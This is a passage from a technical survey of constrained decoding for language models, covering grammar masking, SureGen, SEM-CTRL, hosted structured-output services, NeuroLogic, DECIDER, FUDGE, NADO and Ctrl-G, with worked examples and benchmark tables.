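| Hard disk | 256, 512 or 1024 | none | 1024 |
| Battery | standard or extended | standard | extended, filled in without the model |

Choosing the i7 had already determined the battery, because an i7 needs at least 16 GB of memory and that much memory needs the extended battery. If the model chose the battery first and picked the standard one, the solver would leave only the i5 for the processor, which avoids the dead end described above.

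The same steps work for numbers. If x is a whole number from 1 to 4, y is 1 or 2, and x + y must be less than 4, the solver reduces x to 1 or 2. It can represent large or unbounded ranges as intervals, without listing every value.

The rules can still be satisfied after each step, so every completed configuration is valid. But SureGen still has the distortion that local masking causes. Of the 108 possible laptops, 45 satisfy all three rules, and only three of those have a standard battery, all with an i5, 8 GB of memory and integrated graphics. If the user asks for a standard battery and the model begins with an i7, the forward version can only produce a laptop with an extended battery. A second version can go back and change the processor.

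The experiments covered 89 problems from product configuration, software feature selection and general constraint solving, some with thousands of variables. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Previti and colleagues compared SureGen with a propose-and-reject method, in which the model proposes a value and the solver checks whether the configuration can still be completed. If it cannot, the program blocks that value and calls the model again.

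SureGen was faster on most problems and needed far fewer model calls. The propose-and-reject method exceeded the 20-minute time limit on three problems, and SureGen also exceeded it on one of those. On four more problems, all involving real numbers, the propose-and-reject method failed because the model returned values outside the grammar. Previti and colleagues suspect that blocking values one at a time left ranges too fragmented for the masking software to handle. SureGen's advantage comes partly from filling in values itself, which it did for 51.0% of the variables in the median problem.

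The solver took a median of 1.1% of SureGen's running time, and less than 10% on about nine in ten problems. However, Previti and colleagues selected problems on which the solver could repeat its analysis within their experimental budget, so these figures are not evidence about harder rules. The solver's share was also low partly because the model calls were slow.

### Searching for a valid answer that is also correct

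A valid answer can still fail the task. Albinhassan and colleagues illustrate this with a puzzle that starts with a red, a green and a blue block on a table. The goal is to stack them with red on top, blue in the middle and green at the bottom.

| Plan | Result |
|---|---|
| Pick up red, pick up green, stack blue on green | Fits the grammar, but the hand can hold only one block |
| Pick up blue, stack it on red, pick up green, stack it on blue | Every move is legal, but the tower is wrong |
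| Pick up blue, stack it on green, pick up red, stack it on blue | Every move is legal and the tower is right |

SEM-CTRL uses an Answer Set Grammar to block illegal moves and a tree search to find a plan that reaches the goal. To decide which tokens to block, it keeps every partial parse of the text so far. For each candidate token, a logic solver checks whether at least one parse can accept the token without violating a condition. Only 1 to 15 tokens pass this test at each step, out of a vocabulary of more than 128,000, so the search can keep them all. An ordinary tree search over tokens has to ignore most of the vocabulary to limit computation, and may discard the solution.

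In the search tree, each node is an unfinished text and each branch is a legal next token. A round of search starts at the root and repeatedly follows the branch with the highest value of

Q(s, x) + β(s) q(x | s) √N(s) / (1 + N(s, x)).

Q(s, x) is the average reward of the texts that have gone through that branch, N(s, x) is the number of times the search has taken it, and N(s) is the total for all branches from s. The first term favours branches that have led to good results. The second favours tokens that have high probability under the masked model but that the search has rarely tried. β(s) sets the balance between the two terms. When the search reaches the edge of the tree, it adds the legal next tokens, completes the text with the masked model, scores the result and updates the averages along the path.

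The reward is 1 for a valid text that reaches the goal. Otherwise it is the negative of the distance to the goal, which a separate program calculates. For the block puzzles, the distance comes from a standard planning heuristic, with a penalty for long plans.

Albinhassan and colleagues tested the parts separately on 50 block puzzles. The figures below show the percentage of puzzles that Llama models with 1 billion and 70 billion parameters solved. "Best of many" means generating multiple complete plans and keeping the one with the best score.

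| Model and method | No mask | Grammar only | Full rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, greedy | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1B, best of many | 6 | 6 | 56 |
| 1B, tree search | 12 | 38 | 76 |
| 70B, greedy | 30 | 30 | 40 |
| 70B, best of many | 66 | 66 | 90 |
| 70B, tree search | 46 | 62 | 98 |

Enforcing the full rule made every plan legal with every method, but legality alone did little to solve the puzzles. Greedy decoding with the small model still solved only 6% of them. Most of the gain came from combining the full rule with a method that tries several plans. Enforcing only the grammar made no difference without tree search, probably because the models already wrote nearly all their plans in the right format.

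On the full set of 600 block puzzles, SEM-CTRL solved 74.0% with the small model and 96.8% with the large one. It also solved every problem in six other sets, which covered string tasks, graph colouring and small Sudoku grids. OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025, solved 98.5% of the block puzzles, which was not significantly different from 96.8%, but only 75% of the graph-colouring problems. SEM-CTRL had an advantage in this comparison because its search receives a programmed measure of progress towards the goal, which o4-mini did not have. The results also don't show how SEM-CTRL compares with current models.

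The method is also slow. With the large model, checking the conditions added an average of 36 seconds per block puzzle and 123 seconds per string task to the model's own running time. The method suits problems with precise rules and a computable measure of success, but few writing tasks have both.

### Access and production systems

Masking happens after the model computes its token probabilities and before it selects a token, so whoever runs the model has to apply it. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can do this. Chen and colleagues excluded closed models from their tests because they could not access the token probabilities.

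Ready-made engines handle the masking for open-weight models. Previti and colleagues used two of them, XGrammar and LLGuidance, through the model-serving program vLLM. XGrammar's *Structural Tag Usage* guide lists JSON schemas, grammars, regular expressions and fixed strings among the rules the engine accepts. The engine can also enforce a rule only after a trigger appears, which is useful for agents because they mix ordinary writing with tool calls. The tools can differ between requests, so the engine often has to compile new rules. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) speed this up in *XGrammar-2* by reusing the parts that different rules share, and report compilation more than six times as fast as in earlier engines, with almost no effect on total generation time.

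With a hosted service, the customer typically sends a schema and the provider enforces it. OpenAI and Anthropic offer this for their recent models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1. *Structured outputs* describes a similar service for models hosted by Databricks. The three providers differ in which parts of a schema they support.

| Service | Supported constraints | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Types, lists of permitted values, text patterns, numeric ranges, list lengths | Every field must be required; at most 5,000 fields and 10 levels of nesting |
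| Anthropic | Types, lists of permitted values, simple text patterns | No numeric ranges, text lengths or recursive schemas; at most 24 optional fields |
| Databricks | JSON schemas | At most 64 keys; no enforcement of text lengths or object sizes |

Anthropic limits optional fields because they cause the growth in automaton and grammar size described earlier. Each optional field roughly doubles part of the grammar's state space, and the service stops compiling a schema after 180 seconds.

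Some OpenAI models accept grammars as well as schemas. OpenAI's *Function calling* guide describes "custom tools", which take free-form text instead of JSON. An example in LangChain's *custom tool* reference attaches a context-free grammar for simple arithmetic to one of these tools.

These services do not guarantee a valid result for every request. According to Dang and colleagues, the OpenAI service, XGrammar and another widely used engine, Outlines, all appear to use local masking, so none ensures that the text finishes within the token limit. OpenAI and Anthropic tell developers to expect incomplete output when a response reaches that limit, and output that ignores the schema when the model refuses a request. Anthropic adds that a value chosen from a fixed list may come back with different capitalisation, without an error message. A program that uses these services therefore needs to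 check why the response stopped and run its own checker on the output. Anthropic's grammar also applies only to the final answer, not to the model's reasoning before it.

SureGen only needs a model interface that accepts a schema, which it uses to send a separate request for each field that has more than one feasible value. SEM-CTRL needs more access to the model, because its mask changes with every token and its search uses the model's probabilities. Budget-aware masking also has to run inside the decoder, so customers of a hosted service can use it only if the provider builds it in.

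## Raising the scores of words that fit the rule

Masking stops a text from breaking a rule but, as the park example showed, does little to help the model satisfy one. Other methods treat the rule as a soft constraint and raise the scores of words that fit it at every step, so the model can work towards satisfying it from the start.

### The CommonGen task

A common test for these methods is *CommonGen* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2019), in which a model is given three to five everyday concepts and must write a sentence that describes an ordinary scene and uses all of them, in any order and any inflection. For "dog", "frisbee", "catch" and "throw", a good answer is "a man throws a frisbee and his dog catches it". A good sentence often needs concepts that are not on the list, such as the man here. Some sentences from models of the time had dogs throwing frisbees, which is grammatical but implausible.

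The concept sets come from captions of photographs and videos, so the concepts in a set occur together in real scenes. The test contains 1,497 sets of four or five concepts. No two concepts from any one of these sets appear together in the training data, so a fine-tuned model cannot rely on pairs it has already seen.

Researchers report two main kinds of score. The first, coverage, is the average share of the required concepts that appear in the output. It is more lenient than the satisfaction rate, because a sentence with four of five concepts counts as 80% rather than as a failure. Coverage of 97% could mean a satisfaction rate anywhere from about 85% to 97%. The second kind compares the output with sentences people wrote for the same concepts. SPICE, for example, compares the objects in the sentences, their attributes and the relations between them. Lin and colleagues' best fine-tuned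 model scored 28.86 on SPICE, while people scored 52.43.

Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2025) tested 36 language models on a newer version of the task that also specifies the order of the concepts.

### NeuroLogic's beam search

Lu and colleagues' NeuroLogic method uses rules of the form described earlier, with "or" clauses joined by "and". For CommonGen, each concept becomes a clause that lists its inflections, such as D(throw) ∨ D(throws) ∨ D(threw).

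Ordinary beam search keeps the k most probable drafts, but NeuroLogic chooses them differently. At each step it generates every one-token extension of the current drafts and then does the following:

1. **Prune.** It discards any draft that has permanently broken a clause, for example by using a forbidden word. It also discards drafts that rank too low on either probability or the number of clauses satisfied.
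2. **Group.** It groups the remaining drafts by which clauses they have permanently satisfied. Drafts that have used "dog" go in one group, and drafts that have used "frisbee" go in another.
3. **Select.** It takes the best draft from each group in turn until it has k drafts.

Without the groups, drafts that use the easy words early would fill the beam, and all of them might then struggle with the same difficult word. Within a group, NeuroLogic ranks drafts by

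probability of the latest token + λ × matched share of a required phrase.

If the rule requires "apple tree" and the draft reads "The boy climbs an apple", the matched share is one half, so with λ = 0.1 the draft gets a bonus of 0.05. The formula gives no bonus for a phrase until its first word appears, so it does not reward words that lead towards the phrase.

When the search ends, NeuroLogic returns the highest-scoring draft among those that satisfy the most clauses. If no draft contains every required word, it returns an incomplete one. Lu and colleagues say NeuroLogic is guaranteed to exclude forbidden words, but in their recipe test its output still contained 0.6 unlisted ingredients for every 100 listed ones, down from 14.3 with ordinary beam search.

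The CommonGen results allow a direct comparison with fine-tuning. All the rows below use GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019.

| Training | Decoding | Coverage (%) | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on CommonGen | Beam search | 82.2 | 27.1 |
| Fine-tuned on CommonGen | Best earlier keyword method | 97.4 | 26.1 |
| Fine-tuned on CommonGen | NeuroLogic | 97.7 | 30.3 |
| None for this task | Beam search | 8.3 | 7.1 |
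| None for this task | NeuroLogic | 96.0 | 31.4 |

NeuroLogic without task training beat fine-tuning with ordinary beam search on both measures. The earlier keyword method had almost the same coverage as NeuroLogic, but its sentences were less like the human ones. The 8.3% is not a useful baseline for current models, because GPT-2 was not built to follow instructions and did not use the list of concepts without training for the task.

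NeuroLogic can also enforce rules that require one word and forbid another. In a translation test, Lu and colleagues required the grammatical form that matched a person's gender and forbade the other. A separate program identified the gender from the pronouns in the English sentence. The German translations expressed the correct gender for 91.0% of people, up from 60.5%.

The number of model calls does not grow with the number of clauses. It is of the same order as in ordinary beam search with the same number of drafts.

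### Keyword copying

A sentence can contain every required word and still sound unnatural. Given "bike", "ride", "sidewalk" and "wheel", NeuroLogic produced "A woman rides a wheeled bike on a sidewalk". "Wheeled" counts as a form of "wheel", so the sentence satisfies the rule, but people rarely mention that a bike has wheels.

Xu and colleagues attribute this to methods that focus on the required words themselves. A person would more likely think of a situation that involves a wheel, and describing it requires other words too. Given the same concepts, their method, DECIDER, produced a sentence about a man who was riding on the sidewalk when a car's wheel hit him, which gives a reason to mention the wheel.

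### How DECIDER judges each word

DECIDER, which Xu and colleagues first posted in March 2024 and last revised in May 2025, favours words related to the missing concepts as well as the concepts themselves. Its CommonGen rule has three parts:

R(x) ← ∃c ∈ C: ¬Y(c) ∧ Rel(x, c)

Rel(x, c) ← Edge(x, c) ∨ Eql(x, c)

Y(c) ← ∃y in the text so far: Eql(c, y)

The first line is the rule introduced earlier. The second line defines two words as related if they are equal or if a database links them. The third defines a concept as covered if the text contains a word equal to it. "Equal" here means having the same stem, so "ran" and "running" both match "run".

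The links come from ConceptNet, a database of everyday concepts and the relations between them. Two concepts in the same CommonGen set often have no direct link, but Lin and colleagues found that in nearly half of the five-concept sets, almost every pair connects through a third concept. DECIDER can raise the probability of these connecting words.

Before the model writes anything, DECIDER expands the rule into a tree. "There is a concept" becomes an "or" with one branch for each concept, and the tips of the branches are simple lookups. At each step, the program works from the tips back to the root. Xu and colleagues give an example in which the text has already used "student" and "enjoy" but not "classroom". For the candidate word "learning", the calculation is as follows:

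1. "Learning" does not equal "classroom", but ConceptNet links the two through the relation "used for". Rel(learning, classroom) is therefore 1.
2. The text has not yet covered "classroom", so ¬Y(classroom) is 1.
3. Both conditions hold, so the "classroom" branch is 1. One true branch is enough, so R(learning) is 1.

"Camping" has no link to "classroom", so its value is 0 even though the model considers it a likely word after "enjoy".

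DECIDER does this for the whole vocabulary at once. It stores the links in a table with a row and a column for every word, and the "classroom" column shows which words are linked to "classroom". The output is a list of truth values, one for each word the model could write next.

By default, each link has a weight between 0 and 1 that depends on the type of relation. "Classroom" gets a value of 1, and words linked to it get less. The weights help because many links are vague. About three quarters of the direct links between concepts in CommonGen's development and test sets are of general types, such as "related to", "is a" or "synonym".

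DECIDER uses the truth values in three places. The first two involve attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the model's next prediction. DECIDER shifts attention towards words in the text so far that fit the rule. It also feeds the required concepts into the model separately and shifts attention towards those that fit. Finally, it shifts the next-word probabilities towards words that fit. Changing attention requires access to the model's internal calculations, which hosted services do not normally provide.

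### The update formula

All three shifts use the same formula. Write P(x) for the original probability of word x, I(x) for its truth value and α for a positive number that sets the strength of the rule. The new probability is

P(x) exp(α I(x) P(x)) / S, where S = Σ P(x) exp(α I(x) P(x)), summed over all words.

A word that does not fit has I(x) = 0, so its factor before rescaling is 1. The factor for a fitting word depends on how probable the word already was. With α = 5, it works like this:

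| Word | Fits the rule | Before | Factor | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely word | Yes | 0.30 | 4.48 | 0.657 |
| Unlikely word | Yes | 0.01 | 1.05 | 0.005 |
| All other words | No | 0.69 | 1 | 0.337 |

The unlikely word fits the rule but loses about half its probability, because its factor is only slightly above 1 and rescaling divides every probability by S, which is 2.045. In this example, a word with a truth value of 1 gains only if its original probability exceeds 0.143.

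Increasing α makes this worse. Xu and colleagues used values of 12 and 24 for CommonGen. With α = 24, the likely word in the table would rise to 0.998 and the unlikely one would fall to 0.00003.

Xu and colleagues made the boost depend on P(x) to avoid large boosts for words to which the model gives a low probability, since these can damage fluency. Multiplying both fitting words by 4.48 would instead give them 0.647 and 0.022, so the unlikely word would gain. DECIDER's formula therefore boosts a fitting word least when the model gives it a low probability, which is also when following the rule requires the largest boost.

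The paper's illustration does not match the formula. It raises "learning" from 0.2 to 0.4 and "classroom" from 0.01 to 0.03. Both words have a truth value of 1, and the formula multiplies the more probable of two such words by the larger factor, so it cannot double "learning" and triple "classroom".

The park example shows how hard it is to choose α. DECIDER's rule cannot require a sentence to *end* with "in the park", but it can favour words related to "park". Suppose that "Children" is related to "park" and "Prices" is not, and that DECIDER adjusts only the first word.

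| α | Sentences that open with "Children" | Sentences that satisfy the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10% | 9.9% |
| 5 | 15.5% | 14.8% |
| 24 | 55.1% | 50.0% |
| 45 | 90.9% | 81.9% |
| Ideal constrained distribution | 90.9% | 100% |

The ending is 90 times as likely after "Children" as after "Prices", so the correct factor is 90, which α = 45 happens to produce. If the base model had given "Children" a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.1, the same α would produce a factor of only 1.6. ConceptNet cannot supply the correct factor either, because it records that two concepts are related, not how likely one is to lead to the other in a sentence.

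Even with the right opening, 18% of sentences would break the rule. Soft scoring can't guarantee that a sentence follows the rule, because words that do not fit keep some probability and the model can stop before it has used every concept. A decoder could also block the end-of-text token until every concept has appeared, but the model might then run out of tokens, as with local masking.

DECIDER's beam search partly makes up for the weak boost. For CommonGen, it fills 16 of the beam's 20 places with the best candidates under the adjusted probabilities and reserves the other four for the most probable required words. An unlikely but required word can therefore enter the beam despite losing probability. This is a form of keyword forcing, so soft scoring alone does not account for DECIDER's high coverage.

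### Which "and" does DECIDER use?

When truth values can lie between 0 and 1, "and", "or" and "not" need numerical definitions. Xu and colleagues adapt theirs from probabilistic soft logic, a method for reasoning with partial truths. For two values p and q, they define:

- not p: 1 − p
- p or q: p + q, capped at 1
- p ∧ q: (p + q) / 2, an average
- p & q: p + q − 1, or 0 if that is negative

The last two are alternative versions of "and". When only one of two conditions is true, the average gives 0.5, while the stricter & gives 0. According to *On Selecting a Conjunction Operation in Probabilistic Soft Logic* (2016), the designers of the original logic chose its operations so that a computer could efficiently find the best truth values for many statements at once. DECIDER only calculates the value of a given formula, so it doesn't need that property and can use either version.

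The choice matters a lot for the CommonGen rule, which the paper prints with ∧. For each missing concept, a word related to none of the concepts gets 1 for "not yet covered" and 0 for "related", which average to 0.5. The "there is a concept" part of the rule adds up these averages. If two concepts are missing, the sum is 1, the same value that a required word gets.

| Concepts still missing | Unrelated word, using the average | Unrelated word, using the stricter "and" |
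|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 or more | 1 | 0 |

CommonGen's test sets contain four or five concepts, so using the average would make every word fully satisfy the rule for most of the sentence. The update would then favour whichever word was already most probable. In the earlier example with α = 5, if a single unrelated word had the 0.69, its probability would rise to 0.94 instead of falling to 0.337.

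The average is a problem even when only one concept is missing. A word fully related to a concept the text has already covered gets 0.5 for that relation and 0.5 for the missing concept, which again adds up to 1.

The experiments probably did not use this version for the CommonGen rule. The worked example gives "camping" a value of 0 while "classroom" is still missing, which fits the stricter "and", whereas the average would give 0.5. The paper does not link to any code that could confirm this. The stricter version is the better choice for implementing the rule, because it also passes a link's weight through unchanged, so 1 and 0.4 give 0.4.

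### Results on CommonGen

Xu and colleagues tested DECIDER on GPT-2-large without fine-tuning it for the task. They ran the other decoding methods on the same model.

| Decoding | BLEU | SPICE | Coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 19.56 | 7.21 | 8.2 |
| Keyword2Text | 16.37 | 21.46 | 84.5 |
| Constrained beam search | 20.47 | 27.17 | 96.5 |
| NeuroLogic | 24.53 | 27.53 | 96.7 |
| DECIDER | 27.03 | 28.52 | 97.1 |

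Keyword2Text also raises the scores of related words, but it finds them by comparing word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words, instead of looking up links in a database. Constrained beam search tracks the required words with a finite automaton.

DECIDER's coverage is only 0.4 points higher than NeuroLogic's, a difference of about 27 of the 6,738 required concepts in the test. Its SPICE score is one point higher, but that lead depends on how well Xu and colleagues ran NeuroLogic. Lu and colleagues reported a SPICE score of 31.4 for NeuroLogic on GPT-2 without task training, which is higher than DECIDER's 28.52. The two studies may have used different settings or sizes of GPT-2, so the comparison is not conclusive.

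The human ratings show where DECIDER differs more clearly. Three paid annotators rated sentences for 100 concept sets from 1 to 3.

| Decoding | Quality | Common sense | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword2Text | 1.36 | 1.48 | 1.92 |
| NeuroLogic | 2.16 | 2.30 | 1.68 |
| DECIDER | 2.21 | 2.33 | 2.21 |

DECIDER was much more informative than NeuroLogic and about equal to it on the other two measures. The informativeness scale suits DECIDER, though, because a sentence that uses only the given concepts gets 1 and one that adds useful related details gets 3. Keyword2Text also beat NeuroLogic on this measure, even though its sentences were much worse. Still, DECIDER added related material without lowering the other ratings.

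Xu and colleagues also tested which parts of the system matter.

| Version | SPICE | Coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full DECIDER | 28.52 | 97.1 |
| Every link counts as 1 | 26.32 | 88.1 |
| No shift in attention to the text so far | 26.25 | 94.5 |
| No shift in attention to the required concepts | 24.12 | 89.2 |
| No shift in next-word probabilities | 19.07 | 69.1 |

The paper calls the second version "hard" because each link is either true or false. It is still a soft rule in the sense used here because it doesn't require any word to appear. This version did worse than NeuroLogic on both measures, so DECIDER's advantage depends on the link weights as well as the logic. It probably did worse because, without weights, a vaguely related word gets the same truth value as the missing concept, so the model can keep adding related words without producing the required one.

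Removing the shift in next-word probabilities hurt results the most, but coverage was still 69.1%, compared with 8.2% for ordinary beam search. Part of that difference probably comes from feeding the concepts into the model and reserving places for them in the beam. No version in this comparison removes the reserved places, so their contribution is unknown.

Xu and colleagues argue that DECIDER takes no longer than ordinary beam search because it can score all words in parallel, but they give no measured times.

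### Finding common interests in conversation

A second experiment tested a less exact requirement, that the model's replies fit a persona. It used PersonaChat, a dataset of conversations in which each speaker has a short description, such as "I am a graduate student". Xu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *COSPLAY*, had found that models given a persona tend to force the conversation towards that persona's interests.

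DECIDER's rule therefore favours keywords from the model's persona, as well as words that ConceptNet links both to that persona and to the user's message. In one example, the user likes to read, and the model's persona includes walking dogs, studying and reading. NeuroLogic replied, "I am a dog walker, but I am also a graduate student," while DECIDER replied, "I play with my dog, but I also like reading."

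To measure consistency, Xu and colleagues used a network that predicts whether a reply supports or contradicts a statement. A reply gains a point for each statement in either speaker's persona that it supports, and loses one for each that it contradicts. The network had 88.2% accuracy on its own test. The table shows the average scores on the original dataset for DialoGPT, which was not trained on PersonaChat, and for P²BOT, a different model that was fine-tuned on it.

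| Decoding | DialoGPT | P²BOT |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| NeuroLogic | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| DECIDER | 0.66 | 0.76 |

DECIDER improved both models, so the rule still helped after fine-tuning. Link weights mattered here too. Without them, DECIDER's score with DialoGPT fell to 0.52, slightly below NeuroLogic's. On a version of the dataset with reworded personas, which makes copying keywords less useful, DialoGPT scored 0.62 with DECIDER and 0.48 with NeuroLogic.

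Annotators also rated 150 replies from 1 to 3. NeuroLogic and DECIDER were about equally consistent with the model's persona, at 2.45 and 2.43. Ordinary beam search scored 2.15 for coherence with what the user had said. DECIDER's rule raised this to 2.28, while forcing persona keywords with NeuroLogic lowered it to 1.95. As with informativeness, however, the top mark for coherence required a reply that found common interests, which DECIDER's rule encourages.

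Related words do not always produce a sensible reply. In another example, the user asks whether the model went to college, and the model's persona mentions a library at home. The rule favours "read", "book" and "school", which connect college with the library. DECIDER generated a reply saying that college had been a great place to read a book, but that the speaker was now home-schooled.

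## Estimating whether the rule can still be met

The correct boost for a token depends on the probability that the finished text will follow the rule if that token comes next. DECIDER's database cannot provide this probability. A decoder with the exact probability for every token could reproduce the ideal constrained distribution exactly. In practice, a decoder has to estimate the probability, and can then correct some of the errors by comparing several drafts.

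### The exact rule for the next token

Write r(s) for the chance that the base model, continuing from the text so far s, ends up with a text that passes the checker. For a finished text, r is the checker's verdict, 1 or 0. For an empty text, it is Z. The ideal probability of the next token x is

g(x | s) = a(x | s) r(sx) / r(s).

To see why, take all the texts the base model could write. The share that begin with s and are valid is a(s) r(s), where a(s) is the probability of writing s first. The share that begin with s, continue with x and are valid is a(s) a(x | s) r(sx). Dividing the second share by the first gives the formula. When we multiply the formula over all the tokens in a text, every r cancels except the first and the last, which leaves a(y) b(y) / Z, as it should. *Controllable Text Generation with Neurally-Decomposed Oracle* (Meng, Peng and colleagues, 2022) derives the same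 formula and shows that no other token-by-token rule produces g.

In the park example, r is 0.01 after "Prices" and 0.9 after "Children", so the formula gives the ideal shares of 9.1% for "Prices" (0.9 × 0.01 / 0.099) and 90.9% for "Children" (0.1 × 0.9 / 0.099).

### What a wrong estimate changes

Suppose a decoder estimates the two chances as 0.1 and 0.8. The products are then 0.09 and 0.08, and rescaling them gives the shares in the second row below. Local masking uses the crudest estimate, treating every chance above zero as 1. The last column assumes that the words after the opening are in the right proportions.

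| Look-ahead | After "Prices" | After "Children" | Open with "Prices" | Open with "Children" | Distance from g (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local masking | 1 | 1 | 90% | 10% | 1.84 |
| Rough estimate | 0.1 | 0.8 | 52.9% | 47.1% | 0.62 |
| Exact | 0.01 | 0.9 | 9.1% | 90.9% | 0 |

Every sentence still ends with "in the park", even though the estimate for "Prices" is ten times too high. The output follows the rule as long as the look-ahead is zero whenever the rule can no longer be met. The other values affect only the proportions, and only through their ratios. Estimates of 0.001 and 0.09 would both be ten times too low but would give exactly the right proportions.

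### Why the exact chance is out of reach

The exact chance of meeting the rule is the sum of the probabilities of all valid continuations. If a sentence must end with "in the park" exactly ten tokens from now, a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens gives more than 10³⁵ ways to fill the first seven. The calculation has no general shortcut, because a language model's next-token probabilities depend on every earlier token, so a sum computed for one beginning cannot be reused for another.

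*Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation* (Zhang, Dang et al., 2023) notes that computing the probability that a text will meet a rule is often intractable, even when the rule only requires a single keyword at the end of a sentence. According to *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025), such probabilities are often provably hard even to approximate.

A decoder could instead sample many continuations and count how many satisfy the rule. But estimating a probability of 0.01 to within about 10% of its value takes roughly 9,900 continuations for a single candidate token at a single step.

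### Trained predictors

A neural network can learn from examples to predict the chance that a finished text will meet the rule. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, train a small classifier on unfinished texts. They label each complete text according to whether it has the desired property, then give every beginning of that text the same label, so the classifier learns to predict whether the finished text will have the property. The decoder multiplies this prediction by the base model's probability for each of the 200 most likely tokens, then rescales the results to sum to 1.

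Yang and Klein tested this on the closing couplets of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets. Given the first line, GPT-2 had to write a second that had ten syllables in the right rhythm, rhymed with the first and ended a sentence. In one case, the line had three syllables left and had to rhyme with "fear". Their decoder, FUDGE, wrote "pretty" and then "clear"; writing "clear" immediately would have put the rhyme too early. FUDGE met all the conditions 44% of the time. A fine-tuned model met them 21% of the time, and the base model never did. The checker was narrow, passing only 45% of Shakespeare's own lines.

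NADO, the method of Meng and colleagues, trains its network on the base model's own outputs, labelled by the checker. This matches the definition of r more closely, because r describes what the base model would write. The training also encourages consistency, meaning that the prediction for a text should equal the average of the predictions after each possible next token, weighted by the base model's probabilities. Meng and colleagues prove that if every prediction is within 10% of the truth, the divergence from g is below 4.0 nats for a 20-token text, with a bound that grows with length. If the predictions are also perfectly consistent, the bound is 0.19 nats at any length.

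NADO works less well for rules that the base model rarely satisfies. If one text in 435 passes, as with the word "amazing" earlier, 10,000 samples contain only about 23 positive examples. Meng and colleagues use a partly trained predictor to generate more valid samples. In *DiNADO*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) report that the training signal can still vanish for rare properties, and they redesign the network to reduce the problem.

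*NeuroLogic A\*esque Decoding* (2021) extends the NeuroLogic beam search by estimating how well each draft will eventually meet the rule. It bases the estimate on possible continuations of the draft, without training a predictor.

None of these methods guarantees a valid text. When a token makes the rule impossible to meet, the network's predicted chance of success is usually small but not zero, so the decoder can still choose that token. Adding a mask would give such tokens zero probability, but only for rules that a mask can enforce. FUDGE considers only the top 200 tokens, which may not include the one it needs, and A\*esque uses a heuristic search that may not find a valid text. A new type of rule also requires a new FUDGE or NADO predictor.

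### Replacing the language model with a simpler one

GeLaTo, a method by Zhang, Dang and colleagues, instead replaces the language model with one simple enough for an exact calculation, but only for the look-ahead. GeLaTo handles required keywords. Its successor, Ctrl-G, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in the 2024 paper that supplied the park example, handles any rule written as a deterministic finite automaton.

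The simpler model is a hidden Markov model. At each position it is in one of h hidden states, and that state determines the probabilities of the current token and the next hidden state. Nothing else about the past affects the future, so one calculation covers all the texts that lead to the same hidden state.

Zhang and colleagues sample texts from the base model and fit the Markov model to them, which they call distillation. For CommonGen, they fitted a Markov model with 32,768 hidden states to 4 million texts from GPT-2-large. The fitting does not use any rule, so a new rule does not require retraining.

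The next step combines the Markov model with the rule's automaton. Let V(k, z, u) be the chance that the text will end in an accepting state if the Markov model is in hidden state z, the automaton is in state u, and k tokens remain. With no tokens left, V is 1 for accepting states and 0 for the others. For larger k,

V(k, z, u) = Σ P(z′ | z) P(x | z′) V(k − 1, z′, δ(u, x)),

summed over every next hidden state z′ and every token x. Here δ(u, x) is the automaton's next state. The program works backwards from k = 0, so it always has the values it needs. Texts can be shorter than the limit, because the program pads them with end-of-text tokens.

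In the earlier example of three random digits with exactly one 1, each digit is a coin toss. A Markov model with a single hidden state describes the tosses perfectly, so only the automaton's state matters.

| Digits left | No 1 so far | One 1 so far | Two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| 2 | ½ | ¼ | 0 |
| 3 | ⅜ | ⅛ | 0 |

If the first digit is 0, two digits remain and no 1 has appeared yet, so the look-ahead is ½. If the first digit is 1, the look-ahead is ¼. The decoder therefore starts with 0 two thirds of the time, and each valid text gets its ideal probability of ⅓, whereas local masking gave 100 a probability of ½. Budget-aware masking uses a similar table but records only whether each entry is above zero.

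At each step of writing, Ctrl-G does the following:

1. The base model computes a probability for every token.
2. For each token, the program finds the automaton's next state and updates the probabilities of the hidden states.
3. It averages the values of V over the hidden states, which gives the token's look-ahead.
4. It multiplies the look-ahead by the base model's probability, rescales and samples.

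In the park example, the automaton is in the same state after "Prices" as after "Children", because neither word begins the required phrase, so the difference in their look-ahead values comes from the hidden states. Suppose one hidden state produces mostly business news and another mostly outdoor scenes, with V values of 0.0125 and 0.8875. If "Prices" indicates the business state with probability 0.9, its look-ahead is 0.9 × 0.0125 + 0.1 × 0.8875 = 0.1. If "Children" indicates the outdoor state with the same probability, its look-ahead is 0.8. These are the rough estimates used above.

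### The cost and the guarantee

Zhang and colleagues show that the extra time for a text of n tokens is O(nmh²), where m is the number of transitions in the automaton and h is the number of hidden states. Doubling the size of the automaton roughly doubles the extra time, and doubling the number of hidden states roughly quadruples it. The extra time per token stays the same as the text grows, but the base model takes longer per token, so it accounts for most of the time on long texts.

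Every text Ctrl-G completes is valid, however poorly the Markov model imitates the language model. If choosing a token would leave no valid ending that fits in the remaining tokens, every term in the sum for V is zero, so that token's probability is zero too. Any token the decoder can choose therefore leaves at least one valid ending possible, and at the last step the text itself must be valid. But if the Markov model gives a valid text a probability of zero, Ctrl-G can never write that text.

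Zhang and colleagues compare Ctrl-G with Guidance, a library that uses masking, on the rule that a sentence must end with "in the park". Guidance produced "silhouette of suspected ... an heavily secured.in the park", while Ctrl-G produced "A man and a woman are walking in the park". They chose one example of each, so the comparison illustrates the difference but does not measure it.

If the base model has been fine-tuned to use keywords in its prompt, its probabilities already favour words that lead to those keywords, so multiplying by the look-ahead in step 4 would count the rule twice. GeLaTo instead takes a weighted geometric mean of the base model's probabilities and the Markov model's probabilities under the rule. Tokens that make the rule impossible still get zero probability.

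### Results for Ctrl-G in 2024

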